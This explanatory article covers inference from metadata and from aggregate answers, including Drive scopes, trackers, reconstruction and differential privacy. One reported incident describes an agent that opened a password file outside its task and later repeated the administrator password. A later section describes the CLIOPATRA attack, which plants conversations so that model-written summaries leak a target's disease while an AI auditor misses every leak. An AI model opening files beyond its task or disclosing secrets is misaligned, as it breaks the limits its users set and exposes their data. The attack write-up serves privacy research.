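# What language models can infer about protected content from metadata

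## What are metadata, access tiers and inference?

Metadata is data about a file or message other than its content. For a file on a company's server, it includes the file's name, size, folder and owner, and the dates it was created and changed. For a message crossing a network, it includes the length and timing of the message's packets, which an eavesdropper can record even when the message is encrypted. Many computer systems set separate permissions for metadata and content, so a person or program may see that a document exists without being able to open it.

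An access tier is a level of permission that determines what a user or program may see. A metadata-only tier shows metadata and withholds content. How well it protects the content depends on how little the metadata reveals about it, and this protection is open to doubt because of inference, which means working out a protected fact from permitted information without reading the protected item. For example, someone who glimpses "Redundancy_list_March.xlsx" on a colleague's screen could guess that redundancies are planned without opening the file. Language models, the software behind chatbots, can draw similar conclusions across a whole company's storage, so the distinction between seeing a file and reading it is worth reconsidering.

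### Listing and reading in Google Drive

Google Drive, a cloud-storage service, separates permission to see metadata from permission to read content. To access someone's Drive, an outside program must request one or more "scopes", Google's term for named permissions. Google's *DriveScopes* reference describes the scope drive.metadata.readonly as permission to "See information about your Google Drive files". It describes the broader scope drive.readonly as permission to "See and download all your Google Drive files".

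Each request to Google Drive needs a permission, called a scope, and some scopes give access to metadata but not to file contents. According to Google's *Method: files.list*, a program can fetch a list of files with any of eight scopes, including the metadata scopes. To fetch a file's contents, it needs one of the three scopes in Google's *Method: files.download*, none of which is a metadata scope. The main permission levels compare as follows.

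| Scope | Can list | Can download | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| drive | all files | all files | all files |
| drive.readonly | all files | all files | nothing |
| drive.file | files the user uses with this app | the same files | the same files |
| drive.metadata | all files | nothing | metadata only |
| drive.metadata.readonly | all files | nothing | nothing |

A Google Drive file's metadata includes its name, its size in bytes, the times it was created and last changed, the last person to change it, a free-text description and the ID of its parent folder, according to Google's *Class* page for the Drive file record. Each folder has its own record, including a name, so a program can follow the IDs upward and rebuild the whole path. Uploaded files such as PDFs also have checksums, which are short strings computed from the content; identical files have identical checksums. For photographs,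 the metadata can include the latitude and longitude stored in the image, according to Google's *REST Resource* page for an older version of the interface. That page also describes a version number that rises with every change on the server, even changes the requesting user cannot see. Google supplies the link to a file's thumbnail, a small preview picture, only if the program can access the file's content.

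Google classifies both metadata scopes as "restricted", as it does full read access, and an app may need a security assessment before it can use a restricted scope. The drive.file scope, which lets an app read only the files a person uses with it, is not restricted. An app that sees the name of every file a person owns therefore gets more scrutiny than one that reads the contents of a few.

Gmail also has a metadata-only scope. Google's *Method: users.messages.list* specifies that a program using this scope cannot use the search parameter. The page gives no reason, but a program that could search for every message containing a word such as "merger" could uncover the messages' content one word at a time.

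### Why an agent might hold a metadata-only tier

An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as file listing, search and web access, over many steps. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a model calling tools in a loop on a user's behalf. The user might ask for a summary of recent emails about an event, saved to a text file. The model searches the mailbox, looks at the results, retrieves the messages that seem relevant and writes the file, choosing each step based on the last.

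Security engineers have long held that a program should have only the permissions its job requires, a rule called least privilege. A developer can set those permissions in advance for an ordinary app, but an agent has no fixed job. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to post a comment on one item in a software project's issue tracker and then to summarize that item, and the permissions it needs change between the two requests. More access helps the agent do better work but increases the damage when something goes wrong.

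One option is a metadata-only tier, since an agent that tidies folders, reports who can see what, or points a person to the right document can do much of its work from names and dates. Google's rules encourage this, as *Requesting Minimum Scopes* tells developers to request only the information their service needs. The Drive connector from LangChain, a software library for building language-model applications, accepts five scopes, two of them metadata-only.

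Some developers have requested more access than their apps needed. In *The Curious Case of the PDF Converter that Likes Mozart*, Harkous, Rahman and colleagues (2016) picked 100 featured Drive apps in May 2015 and tested each by hand. Of these, 76 requested access to every file, and 64 of those 76 did not need it. Only three requested read-only metadata.

An incident in *PrivacyPeek* (2026), an audit of the information that agents acquire, shows what the narrow tier can prevent. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, was asked to email a project update to a colleague, with only the user's mailbox in scope. One of its four tool calls opened a file named "private_server_information_and_passwords.json". The task gave the agent no reason to open the file, so only the name could have prompted it. The agent left the contents out of its main answer, but when a follow-up question asked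 about the file, it repeated the administrator password exactly. This single case doesn't show how often agents do this. If the agent had been allowed to list files but not read them, the call would have failed, though the agent would still have known from the file's name where the passwords were.

### Project Heron

A fictional example will serve from here on. A company lets an agent list its shared storage so that the agent can keep the folders in order. The agent may list, but not open, the folder "Board/2026-11/Project Heron", which holds three files:

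- "Heron_valuation_v7_FINAL.xlsx", 1,000,003 bytes, last changed at 02:13 on 14 November
- "Heron_NDA_signed.pdf"
- "Retention_pool_draft.docx"

An NDA, or non-disclosure agreement, is a contract companies sign before sharing private figures, so talks with an outside party have probably started. A valuation is an estimate of what a business or asset is worth, and this is the seventh version. A retention pool is money set aside to persuade staff to stay, which companies tend to need when a business is about to change owners. The path points to the board of directors, and someone considered the matter sensitive enough to give it a code name.

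Each clue has a routine explanation on its own. Companies sign NDAs with suppliers and value themselves for tax purposes or share schemes. But it is hard to explain all of the clues in one board folder this way, and a reasonable observer would conclude that the company is preparing a deal, most likely a purchase, a sale or a merger.

The time of the last change is only weak evidence that someone was editing the valuation to meet a deadline. The recorded time is 02:13 on Saturday, 14 November 2026, but if the server uses UTC, the international reference time, the edit happened at 21:13 on Friday in New York. A program may also have saved the file automatically.

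The listing does not reveal the price, because a workbook of 1,000,003 bytes could contain any price and nothing else in the listing narrows it down. It also does not identify the other party or show whether the company is buying or selling. An observer with more prior knowledge (what the observer knew or could guess before seeing the metadata) might infer more. For example, someone who had already heard that a particular rival was looking for a buyer would learn much more from the same three file names.

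### Four degrees of disclosure

"The agent learned about the deal" could mean it learned that an item exists, what kind of item it is, a specific value in it, or its full text.

The listing shows that the files exist. It also largely shows what kind of files they are, because the extensions identify a spreadsheet, a PDF and a word-processor document, and the names indicate what each one is for. Most specific values stay hidden unless someone puts them in a file name. The NDA's file name, for example, discloses that the agreement is signed, which is a fact about the document's contents. If an analyst had saved the workbook as "Heron_valuation_41_per_share.xlsx", the listing would have disclosed the price too.

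An observer ordinarily cannot recover a document's full text from its metadata. If the metadata includes a checksum, however, an observer who has obtained a copy of the document elsewhere can compute that copy's checksum and see whether the company holds the identical file. This method can only confirm a text the observer already has.

These degrees are not in order of harm. For example, a share trader would pay more to know that Project Heron exists than to read the full retention pool draft.

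All of this comes from information that the system is designed to show. A side channel is an unintended source of information in how a system behaves, such as timing or message size. İleri, Chajed and colleagues give an example from storage in *Proving confidentiality in a file system using DISKSEC*. Some file systems save space by storing identical blocks of data only once. Suppose such a system also lets every user see how many blocks are free. An attacker with no permission on the victim's file can write a guess at its data into his own file and check the count. New data would use up a free block, so if the count stays the same, the system already held that block and the guess was right.

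### Noninterference

Noninterference is a strict definition in computer science of a system that leaks no information. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, credits it to Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does can influence what the second group later sees. For access tiers, this means that what a low-tier user sees does not depend on high-tier data.

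Rushby makes this exact by treating the computer as a machine that starts in a fixed state and processes a sequence of actions, written α. A user then performs one more action, *a*, and observes the output, test(α, *a*). Write dom(*a*) for the group to which that user belongs, and purge(α, dom(*a*)) for the same sequence with every action deleted that comes from someone who must not influence that group. The system is secure if, for every α and every *a*,

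$$\text{test}(\alpha, a) = \text{test}(\text{purge}(\alpha, \text{dom}(a)), a)$$

In other words, replay the history with the secret-keepers cut out of it, and the low-tier user must get the same answer.

Project Heron fails this test. The history α includes the board's staff creating the folder and saving three files, and *a* is the agent's request for a listing. The agent gets three file names with the real history, but nothing when the staff's actions are purged, because the folder then doesn't exist.

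Purdue University's lecture notes *Non-interference and Non-deducibility* give a simpler test for programs, which is to change only the secret, hold every other input fixed, and see whether the output changes. If an analyst adds a sheet to the workbook, its size changes from 1,000,003 bytes, and the listing changes too. Renaming the file also changes the listing. A visible name or size therefore breaks noninterference, whether or not anyone can use it.

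This differs from the usual way of writing security rules, access control, which specifies who may open what. Rushby objects that access-control rules describe a mechanism without stating its goal, so a system can follow them exactly and still be plainly insecure. The agent's permissions are a mild example, because they stop it from opening the workbook, as the rule requires, but it has still found out about the deal.

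Most useful systems cannot satisfy noninterference. Even a password prompt breaks it, since a rejected guess shows that the password is something else. To satisfy it, the company would have to show the agent the same listing whatever the board did, which would make the agent useless for tidying the board's folders. When İleri and colleagues built a file system with a machine-checked proof of confidentiality, they chose a weaker goal, which they call data noninterference. What an observer sees must not depend on the contents of protected files, but it may include their lengths and the directory entries. Under this rule, if the price in the Heron workbook changed from 40 million to 45 million and the file stayed the same length, an observer without read permission could detect no difference.

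That is roughly the guarantee one would expect from a metadata-only tier. Drive's metadata does not quite meet it, because a checksum changes when a single digit in the file changes, and a photograph's coordinates come from inside the image file. But even a system that met it fully would not hide the deal. The person who typed the name "Heron_valuation_v7_FINAL" knew what the workbook was for, and a proof about the file system does not rule out that link between name and content.

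Under a looser definition, nondeducibility, information flows only when an observation lets the observer rule out some possible value of the secret. The Heron listing rules out no price, so the price has not leaked, which seems right. But the listing also doesn't strictly rule out that Project Heron is a training exercise with invented files, so under this definition the deal has not leaked either. The Purdue University notes describe a system where this problem is severe. When a low-tier user requests a letter of a secret file, the system returns the true letter 99.9% of the time and a random one otherwise. No answer excludes any letter, so the system satisfies the definition, yet the user can read almost the whole file. The agent's conclusion about the deal is likewise very probable but not certain, so measuring how much the agent has learned requires a definition of leakage that uses probabilities.

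## How can permitted answers reveal a forbidden fact?

A statistical database answers questions about groups of people but withholds individual records. A hospital might let researchers count its diabetic patients, or a company might let managers see each department's total wages. Computer scientists have studied how such databases leak since the 1970s, and their results are more exact than anything one can say about Project Heron. An attacker may be able to work out a person's record just by subtracting one permitted answer from another, whereas inferring a deal from the filename "Heron_NDA_signed.pdf" takes some knowledge of how companies behave.

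Access controls don't help, because the attacker asks only permitted questions. In *Data Security*, Denning and Denning therefore treat inference controls as a separate safeguard, meant to stop a questioner from deducing confidential facts by comparing the answers to a well-chosen series of statistical questions.

### Minimum group sizes and trackers

If a database gives the total for a group of one, it reveals that person's own figure. The system can prevent this by refusing questions about groups smaller than a minimum size, *k*. It must also refuse questions about nearly everyone. Otherwise, in a database of *n* people, someone could take the total for all of them and subtract the total for all but one to get the remaining person's figure. The largest permitted group is therefore *n* − *k*.

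Suppose a company has ten employees and a minimum of three, so managers may ask only about groups of three to seven. The legal department has five people, one of them a woman. A manager who asks for the total salary of the women in Legal is refused. The manager then asks for the total salary of everyone in Legal (400,000) and of the men in Legal (310,000). Both questions are allowed because the groups have five and four people, and the difference between the answers, 90,000, is the woman's salary.

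Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979), in *The Tracker*, call a group like the men in Legal an individual tracker, an idea they credit to Jan Schlörer. The attacker starts with a description that fits only the target and splits it into two parts, A and B, such as "in Legal" and "female". The tracker T is everyone who fits A but not B. For any total *q*,

$$q(A \text{ and } B) = q(A) - q(T)$$

Head counts of five people in Legal and four men there confirm that the description fits only one person. Counts can also reveal whether something is true of her. Suppose the manager asks how many people in Legal are men, have taken sick leave this year, or both. The answer is five if the woman has taken sick leave and four if she hasn't. If the groups are too small to query, the attacker can add the same unrelated people to both groups, then subtract one count from the other to cancel them out.

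An attacker needs a new individual tracker for each target, but a general tracker works on everyone in the database. It is any group T with at least 2*k* and at most *n* − 2*k* members. To find the total for a forbidden small group C, the attacker adds C to T, then adds C to everyone outside T:

$$q(C) = q(C \text{ or } T) + q(C \text{ or not } T) - q(T) - q(\text{not } T)$$

The first two terms together count everyone once and the members of C one extra time, so subtracting the total for everyone leaves C. Denning and colleagues apply this to a university college with twelve people and a minimum group size of two, using the seven men as the tracker. The men earn \$104,000 and the women \$90,000, or \$194,000 in total. The men plus any female computer science professors earn \$119,000. The women plus any female computer science professors earn \$90,000, because those professors are already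 counted among the women. The only female computer science professor therefore earns \$119,000 + \$90,000 − \$194,000 = \$15,000.

A general tracker can exist only if *k* is at most a quarter of *n*. The ten-person company has none, because the group would need at least six members and at most four. But an individual tracker still exposed the woman in Legal. Raising *k* further doesn't reliably stop individual trackers, and it leaves honest users few questions they can ask.

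Trackers are also easy to find. In a medical database that Schlörer studied, ten or fewer characteristics were enough to single out 98 of 100 randomly chosen records. Someone who knows ten such facts about a patient can find an individual tracker, if one exists, within 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 queries. Schlörer also calculated that, if every value in a category is equally common, often more than 99% of the possible groups are general trackers, so an attacker could find one by guessing. Denning and colleagues had no definitive study of real databases, but they concluded that "Compromise is straightforward and cheap." They also noted that a database with more varied people has more useful statistics but is more likely to have a tracker.

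The same subtraction works on file storage. If a system hides one file from a listing but still counts it in the folder's total size, anyone who can see the other files can calculate the size of the hidden one.

### Auditing the questions

The minimum-size rule fails because it checks each question on its own. Query auditing checks each new question against all the earlier ones and refuses to answer if the combined answers would reveal a protected value. In the ten-person company, an auditor would answer the question about Legal and then refuse the one about the men in Legal.

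Whether a set of answers is safe can depend on what kind of value is hidden. *Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides by Shmatikov, gives three equations that one can read as answers about a secret redundancy list. Exactly one of Ana, Ben and Cal is on the list, exactly one of Ben and Dee is, and exactly one of Ana and Dee is. Ana and Ben must then have the same status, since each is the opposite of Dee. They can't both be on the list, because the first answer allows only one name. So neither is, and Cal and Dee both are. If the hidden values had been amounts of money and the answers their totals, many combinations would have fitted, and the answers would not have revealed anyone's figure.

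*The future of statistical disclosure control* (Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer, 2018) names two practical problems with refusing queries. Keeping track of every past question takes a lot of computation, and users can collude. For example, one manager can ask about Legal and another about the men in Legal, and neither has a suspicious history. A company that runs several agents under separate accounts has the same problem unless the auditor pools their questions.

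Refusals can also reveal protected information. In an example that Shmatikov takes from Kobbi Nissim, a user asks for the sum of three numbers and gets 15, then asks for the largest of the three and gets a refusal. An answer of 8 would be harmless, because the user wouldn't know which of the three numbers was 8. Only an answer of 5 would expose a number, because all three would then have to be 5. The refusal therefore reveals all three numbers.

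A refusal and a later answer can also together reveal a protected score. Suppose three test scores lie between 0 and 100, and the auditor refuses whenever an answer would reveal a score to within one point. It refuses to give the sum of the first two scores, so they must both be close to 0 or both close to 100. Then it reports that the second and third add up to 50. The second can't be close to 100, so the first two are close to 0 and the third is close to 50.

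The remedy is called simulatable auditing, for which Shmatikov's slides cite a 2005 paper by Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim. The auditor decides whether to answer without looking at the hidden data, using only the new question and the questions and answers the user already has. The user could have predicted any refusal, so it gives them no new information. But the auditor must also refuse harmless questions. After reporting that three numbers add up to 15, it must refuse to name the largest, even when the largest is 8.

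### Noise and reconstruction

A database can add random error, or noise, to its answers instead of refusing to give them. A tracker then gives only an approximate salary. But an attacker who can ask many questions can remove much of the uncertainty. In *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* (2003), Dinur and Nissim worked out how much noise is needed to prevent this.

*The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains a simplified form of the result. A database holds *n* people, each with a secret that is either 0 or 1, such as whether they have a criminal record. The attacker knows everything about them except the secrets, and can ask how many people in a group have a 1. Each answer may be off by up to *E*.

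Suppose first that the attacker can ask about every possible group, which takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> questions. The attacker then picks any list of secrets that fits all the answers to within *E*. That list is wrong about at most 4*E* people. If it were wrong about more, it would have either a 0 in place of a true 1 for more than 2*E* people, or a 1 in place of a true 0 for more than 2*E* people. The list's count for that group of people would then differ from the true count by more than 2*E*. But the attacker has asked about that group, and both counts are within *E* of the database's answer, so they can differ by at most 2*E*. So if every answer is off by up to 5% of *n*, the attacker still recovers at least 80% of the secrets.

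No one can ask 2<sup>*n*</sup> questions about a database of any size. Dinur and Nissim's second attack needs only some multiple of *n* questions about random groups. The attacker feeds the answers into a linear program, a standard method for finding numbers that satisfy many inequalities at once, and rounds each result to 0 or 1. With high probability, the number of people it gets wrong is at most a constant times *E*². The attack therefore recovers most of the secrets when

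$$E \ll \sqrt{n}$$

For 10,000 people, √*n* is 100. If the answers are off by at most 10, the attacker gets on the order of 100 people wrong and the other 9,900 or so right. To stop this attack, the errors have to reach roughly 100, or 1% of the population.

Noise of that size stops this attack but doesn't guarantee privacy. Cohen and colleagues imagine a database that discards a random half of its records and scales up its answers from the rest. Its errors are around √*n*, and no attacker can reconstruct the discarded half, but it may reveal everything about the people whose records remain.

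Reconstruction has worked on real systems. Cohen and Nissim's *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (2018) describes their successful attack on Diffix, a commercial system that tried to prevent reconstruction with less noise than the theory calls for. Their original attack required a complete list of the clients' ID numbers, so they also used simulations to test whether an attacker could infer the IDs. In those simulations, a personal laptop solved every linear program in under four seconds. The US Census Bureau carried out a larger reconstruction in 2018, and Cohen and colleagues say this motivated the bureau to adopt differential privacy for its 2020 census data.

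### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a limit on how much any one person's record can affect what a database releases. The standard textbook is by Dwork and Roth (2014), *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*. Take two databases, *D* and *D′*, that are identical except that one of them contains one extra person. A randomized way of answering, *M*, is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible outputs,

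$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

The smaller ε is, the harder it is to tell from the output whether the person was in the database.

For counts and sums, the usual method is to add noise from the Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides. Noise of size *z* has probability density

$$\frac{1}{2b} e^{-|z|/b}, \qquad b = \frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}$$

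where Δ is the most that one person can change the answer. The average size of the noise, ignoring its sign, is *b*.

Suppose a company reports how many of its staff are receiving counselling. One person changes the count by at most 1, so with ε = 0.5 the noise scale *b* is 2. A manager knows of 11 people in counselling and wonders whether a particular colleague is the twelfth. The database reports 13. If the true count is 12, the noise was 1 and the density is ¼*e*<sup>−0.5</sup>, or 0.152. If the true count is 11, the noise was 2 and the density is ¼*e*<sup>−1</sup>, or 0.092. The ratio of the first density to the second is *e*<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 1.65. If the manager was 50% sure beforehand that the colleague was in counselling, they should now be 62% sure, and no other reported number could have made them more certain. The reported count will be within 6 of the true count 95% of the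 time.

Protection weakens as answers accumulate. Ten answers that each guarantee ε = 0.5 together guarantee only ε = 5, which raises the maximum allowed ratio from about 1.65 to about 148.

Differential privacy suits totals over large groups, because the noise depends on how much one person can contribute, not on the size of the group. If no salary exceeds 200,000, a pay total at ε = 0.5 needs noise averaging 400,000. That is as large as the legal department's total of 400,000, so it hides both that total and the woman's salary. For an employer with 10,000 staff and a wage bill of 600 million, the same noise changes the total by less than 0.1% on average.

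Differential privacy conflicts with an accurate list of file names. According to Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer, a differentially private answer does not reveal whether any subject is present or absent, up to a limit set by ε, but a listing is meant to report exactly that. If each file counts as a record, an accurate listing of a folder without "Heron_valuation_v7_FINAL.xlsx" shows that name with probability zero. The formula then requires the probability to be at most *e*<sup>ε</sup> times zero when the folder does contain the file, so the name could never appear. The system would have to leave out real files or make up false ones. It could still safely report that a large shared drive holds about 40,000 documents.

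Large technology companies also use differential privacy, but its guarantees are easy to oversell because any value of ε technically qualifies. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is official US guidance on how to assess vendors' claims.

The definition has the strength of assuming nothing about what the attacker already knows. But it limits only what someone can learn from a person's own record. An observer can still use general patterns, such as the link between smoking and cancer, to draw conclusions about a person who isn't in the database, and no useful database can rule out every inference of this kind.

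### Tracking what a user believes

*Securing Databases from Probabilistic Inference* (Guarnieri, Marinovic and Basin, 2017) describes Angerona, a system that tries to limit what users can infer about secrets from permitted answers. An administrator writes rules limiting how confident each user may become about each secret. Angerona estimates what each user believes, updates the estimate after every answer and refuses any query that would break a rule.

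The paper's example is a medical database with a deliberately simple model of lung cancer. Every patient starts with a 5% chance of the disease, regular smoking adds 25 percentage points, and each parent with cancer adds 15. A patient named Carl has kept his diagnosis private, but a researcher, Mallory, knows that he smokes, which puts his risk at 30% or more. Both of his parents have joined her study, so she may look up their records. If she learns that one parent has cancer, Carl's risk rises to at least 45%. If both do, it is 60%, and she has learned this without opening his record.

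Suppose a rule requires Mallory's belief about Carl to stay below 50%. The system can let her look up one parent but not both. Guarnieri and colleagues recognize that refusals leak information here too. If the system blocked the second lookup only when the second parent had cancer, Mallory could infer the cancer from the refusal. The system therefore has to block the lookup whatever the record contains.

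A simpler policy that ignored the link between relatives would let Mallory reach 60%. One that treated the link as certain would stop even honest researchers from seeing any patient whose relatives hadn't joined the study, however little the record revealed. Working with probabilities avoids both problems, but calculating them can take impractically long. Angerona keeps the calculation practical by restricting the kinds of dependency the model may contain, and it has been proved secure against any attacker that its modelling language can describe.

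That proof depends on an accurate description of what the attacker knows. If Mallory also knows that Carl worked with asbestos, and the description omits this, her confidence may already be past 50% when the system estimates it at 30%. *Don't Be a Tattle-Tale*, a later paper on leakage through links between data items, aims for a stricter standard called full deniability, under which the answers a user receives should reveal nothing about the sensitive data.

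For Project Heron, an administrator could write a rule that the agent must stay less than 50% sure that a deal is under way. But someone would have to estimate how likely the agent thought a deal was beforehand, how much the words "NDA_signed" raise those odds, and how much "Retention_pool" adds. A hospital can take such figures from medical research, but it is much harder to estimate them for every phrase an employee might type into a file name and for everything a language model might know about corporate deals.

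### Private facts in model-written summaries

Some AI companies now use language models to write summaries of what many users have been discussing, which are a new kind of group statistic. Anthropic's system, Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, works in four steps. One model writes a short description of each conversation, with instructions to leave out personal details. Software then groups similar descriptions and discards small groups, for example those with fewer than 50 conversations. A second model writes a title and a two-sentence summary for each remaining group. Finally, a model grades each summary for privacy from 1 to 5, and the system drops those graded 1 or 2.

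*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested whether an outsider could extract one person's medical condition from these summaries. The attacker plants conversations designed to be grouped with the target's and to make the models reveal the target's details. The planted conversations also help the group reach the minimum size, much as unrelated people do in a tracker query.

The researchers ran the attack on a local copy of Clio, not the live system. They mixed 100 invented medical chats with 1,000 real chats from a public collection. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and had a list of 47 possible diseases. Without seeing any summaries, a language model guessed the disease correctly from those facts 22% of the time. The table gives results for four families of models running Clio. In the first column, the attacker always names a disease, with a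 language model's help. In the other two, the attacker uses simple text matching and answers only when a summary appears to name the target's disease.

| Models running Clio | Correct when always answering | Chats where the attacker was confident | Correct when confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 81% | 65% | 98.4% |
| Gemma | 44% | 19% | 100% |
| LLaMA | 42% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 39% | 17% | 100% |

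Claude models leaked least, possibly because Clio's designers wrote its instructions for them. The Claude models tested were two older ones, Haiku 3 and Sonnet 4.5.

The attack weakens as the number of conversations grows, because the planted chats are less likely to end up in the target's group. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the share of chats that leaked fell from 26% among 1,000 conversations to 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. The real Clio can process millions. Still, the few diseases that the attacker extracted at 100,000 were all correct.

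Across the four model families, the attacker confidently extracted a disease from 163 summaries. The auditor flagged none of them and gave more than half of them the top grade. Its stated reasons included that the summaries contained no names or locations, and that age and gender are common demographic details. Each detail is harmless alone, but together they identified one patient. A minimum group size has the same weakness when it is applied to each question separately.

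Annamalai and colleagues also attacked Urania, a similar system with differential privacy. With ε = 25, the attacker's confident answers were right only 15% to 51% of the time, depending on the models, because the noise sometimes put an unrelated disease into a summary. With ε = 50, they were right 58% to 100% of the time. Both settings are very loose. At ε = 25, the formula allows a ratio of about 72 billion, so the improvement came from the noise's practical effect on this attack, not from a meaningful guarantee. Even at these settings, Urania's summaries are noticeably less useful than Clio's and cover fewer topics.

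When the researchers reported the attack, Anthropic acknowledged the general risk, commented on how feasible the attack was and described fixes it was exploring, including better filtering and tighter access. In August 2026 it announced a pilot that lets outside researchers study Claude usage through the system, and it published summaries from that pilot. Anthropic reported that outside testers could not identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the testers did not consider that an outside researcher, or someone the researcher knows, could plant conversations and then read the published summaries. They think the system's privacy now depends mainly on how hard it is to plant enough conversations, possibly millions.

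## How is leakage measured, and why does the observer's ability matter?

Leakage is how much an observation improves the observer's ability to guess the secret. In the attack on Clio, the attacker named the right disease 39% of the time when Claude models wrote the summaries, but a language model got 22% right without seeing them, so the leakage is the rise from 22% to 39%. Accuracy on file listings also has to be compared with a baseline, because if nine in ten documents in a folder are invoices, an observer who always says "invoice" is right 90% of the time without looking at any metadata.

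### Counting right guesses

Call the secret *S* and the observation *O*. Before seeing anything, an observer with one guess does best to name the likeliest value. The chance that this guess is right is the prior vulnerability:

$$V(S) = \max_s \Pr[S = s]$$

After the observation, the observer names whichever value is now likeliest. The average chance of being right, over everything the observer might have seen, is the posterior vulnerability:

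$$V(S \mid O) = \sum_o \Pr[O = o] \, \max_s \Pr[S = s \mid O = o]$$

Min-entropy leakage compares the two, in bits:

$$\text{leakage} = \log_2 \frac{V(S \mid O)}{V(S)}$$

Each bit of leakage doubles the observer's chance of guessing the secret. Geoffrey Smith proposed this measure in 2009, and Aarhus University's lecture slides *Quantitative security* (2025) include the main pages of his paper. The measure is named after min-entropy, which is log<sub>2</sub>(1/*V*), where *V* is the chance of guessing the secret. If that chance is 1 in 1,024, the secret has ten bits of min-entropy. Leakage is the number of bits lost.

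Suppose a folder holds four equally likely kinds of document, and the listing shows only whether a file is large or small. Valuations are always large, memos are always small, and contracts and reports are each large half the time. The table gives the chance of each combination of kind and size.

| Kind | Large | Small |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation | 1/4 | 0 |
| Contract | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Report | 1/8 | 1/8 |
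| Memo | 0 | 1/4 |

Without the listing, any guess is right 1/4 of the time. With it, the observer guesses "valuation" for a large file and "memo" for a small one, and is right 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 of the time. The listing doubles the chance of a correct guess, so it leaks one bit.

One bit is also the most that two size classes can leak. Each possible value of an observation adds at most *V*(*S*) to the sum, so *n* possible values can multiply the chance of a right guess by at most *n*. This limit is of little use for an exact size in bytes, which has millions of possible values.

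A ratio treats a rise from 1% to 2% the same as a rise from 50% to 100%, counting each as one bit. *Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* (2011) therefore also defines an additive version, which subtracts the starting chance from the final one and gives 1 percentage point for the first rise and 50 for the second.

A system that satisfies noninterference leaks zero bits. The measure also gives a sensible result for the system in the Purdue University notes that returns the true letter of a secret file 99.9% of the time. If all 26 letters are equally likely, the chance of guessing correctly rises from 1/26 to just over 99.9%. The system therefore leaks 4.699 bits out of a possible 4.700, even though it satisfies nondeducibility.

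### What a single number can miss

Before Smith's paper, most researchers measured leakage with Shannon entropy, the average of log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*) over the secret's possible values, where *p* is each value's probability. Mutual information is the average fall in entropy after the observation. In the four-document example, entropy falls from 2 bits to 1.5, so the mutual information is half a bit.

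Smith objected that mutual information is a poor measure of the risk that someone will guess the secret. In two of his example programs, the secret is a random 80-bit number. Program A prints the whole number if it is divisible by eight, and otherwise prints 1. Program B always prints the last 11 bits. By Shannon's measure B is slightly worse, leaking 11 bits against A's 10.2. But A reveals the whole number one time in eight, while someone who has seen B's output has a 1 in 2<sup>69</sup> chance of guessing the rest. Min-entropy leakage is about 77 bits for A and 11 for B. A company has a problem like program A's if one in eight of its analysts types the price into the file name.

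Min-entropy leakage doesn't count observations that leave the best guess unchanged. Suppose an observer puts the chance of a deal at 2%, and the most suggestive listing in the company raises it to 40%. "No deal" is still the best guess, so the leakage is zero. But if a share trade earns 10 when there is a deal and loses 1 when there isn't, that listing raises the trade's expected value from −0.78 to +3.4, which makes it worth placing. A more general measure, g-leakage, accounts for this by scoring guesses with a "gain function" that describes what the observer wants, instead of counting only a single right guess.

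*A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (Soares, Alvim and Fernandes, 2025) explains that leakage is harder to measure for a single observation than as an average over all of them. In an example adapted from the paper to Project Heron, an observer thinks there is a 7/8 chance that the workbook is a routine tax valuation, and a 1/16 chance each that it concerns a purchase or a sale. The listing then rules out the routine explanation. The observer now knows that a deal is under way, but the chance of correctly guessing the workbook's purpose has dropped from 7/8 to 1/2, which looks like negative leakage.

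Soares and colleagues score both guesses against the best available account of the truth, which avoids the mistake of scoring the old guess by the observer's old beliefs. Against that account, the old guess, "routine", has no chance of being right and the new one has a 50% chance. A monitor that cuts an agent off once it has learned too much would need a definition of this kind, because the monitor has to assess the particular listing that the agent saw.

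### Dwork's argument about prior knowledge

All these measures depend on what the observer knew beforehand, and a system's designer can't know that for every observer. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that nobody should be able to learn anything about a person from a database that they couldn't have learned without it. Achieving this goal would have removed the problem, but Dwork proved in *Differential Privacy* (2006) that no useful database can achieve it.

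Her example treats a person's exact height as a secret. A database publishes the average height of women of each nationality. An observer who knows that Terry Gross, an American radio presenter, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can use the database to work out Gross's height. Someone with only one of the two facts learns relatively little. This is true whether or not the database includes Gross.

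The proof constructs a piece of side knowledge like this for any useful release. To be useful, a release has to tell people something they couldn't have predicted. Suppose it reports that a hospital treated 3,862 patients, and nobody could have predicted any of those digits. Someone who knows the data adds them one at a time to the digits of a patient's year of birth, 1974, ignoring any carried tens, and writes down the result, 4736. This note reveals nothing on its own, since any year of birth could have produced it. But anyone who also sees the published total can subtract it digit by digit and recover 1974. Dwork's full construction tolerates small errors in the answers, so adding moderate noise to them doesn't prevent the disclosure.

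This side knowledge is contrived, because only someone with access to the data could write the note. The theorem rules out an absolute guarantee but doesn't show that such inferences are common. Ordinary side knowledge can work the same way, though. Suppose a staff newsletter mentions that the company names deals after birds when it is buying and after trees when it is selling. The newsletter doesn't reveal any deal, and the Heron listing alone doesn't show whether the company is buying or selling. An agent that has read both can conclude that it is buying.

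Encryption can achieve something close to Dalenius's goal because only the intended reader has the key. In a database, as Dwork points out, the honest user and the adversary receive the same answers. The same problem arises for an agent with a metadata-only tier, which uses the same file names to tidy the folder and to infer the deal. Dwork therefore aimed for a relative guarantee, differential privacy, instead of an absolute one.

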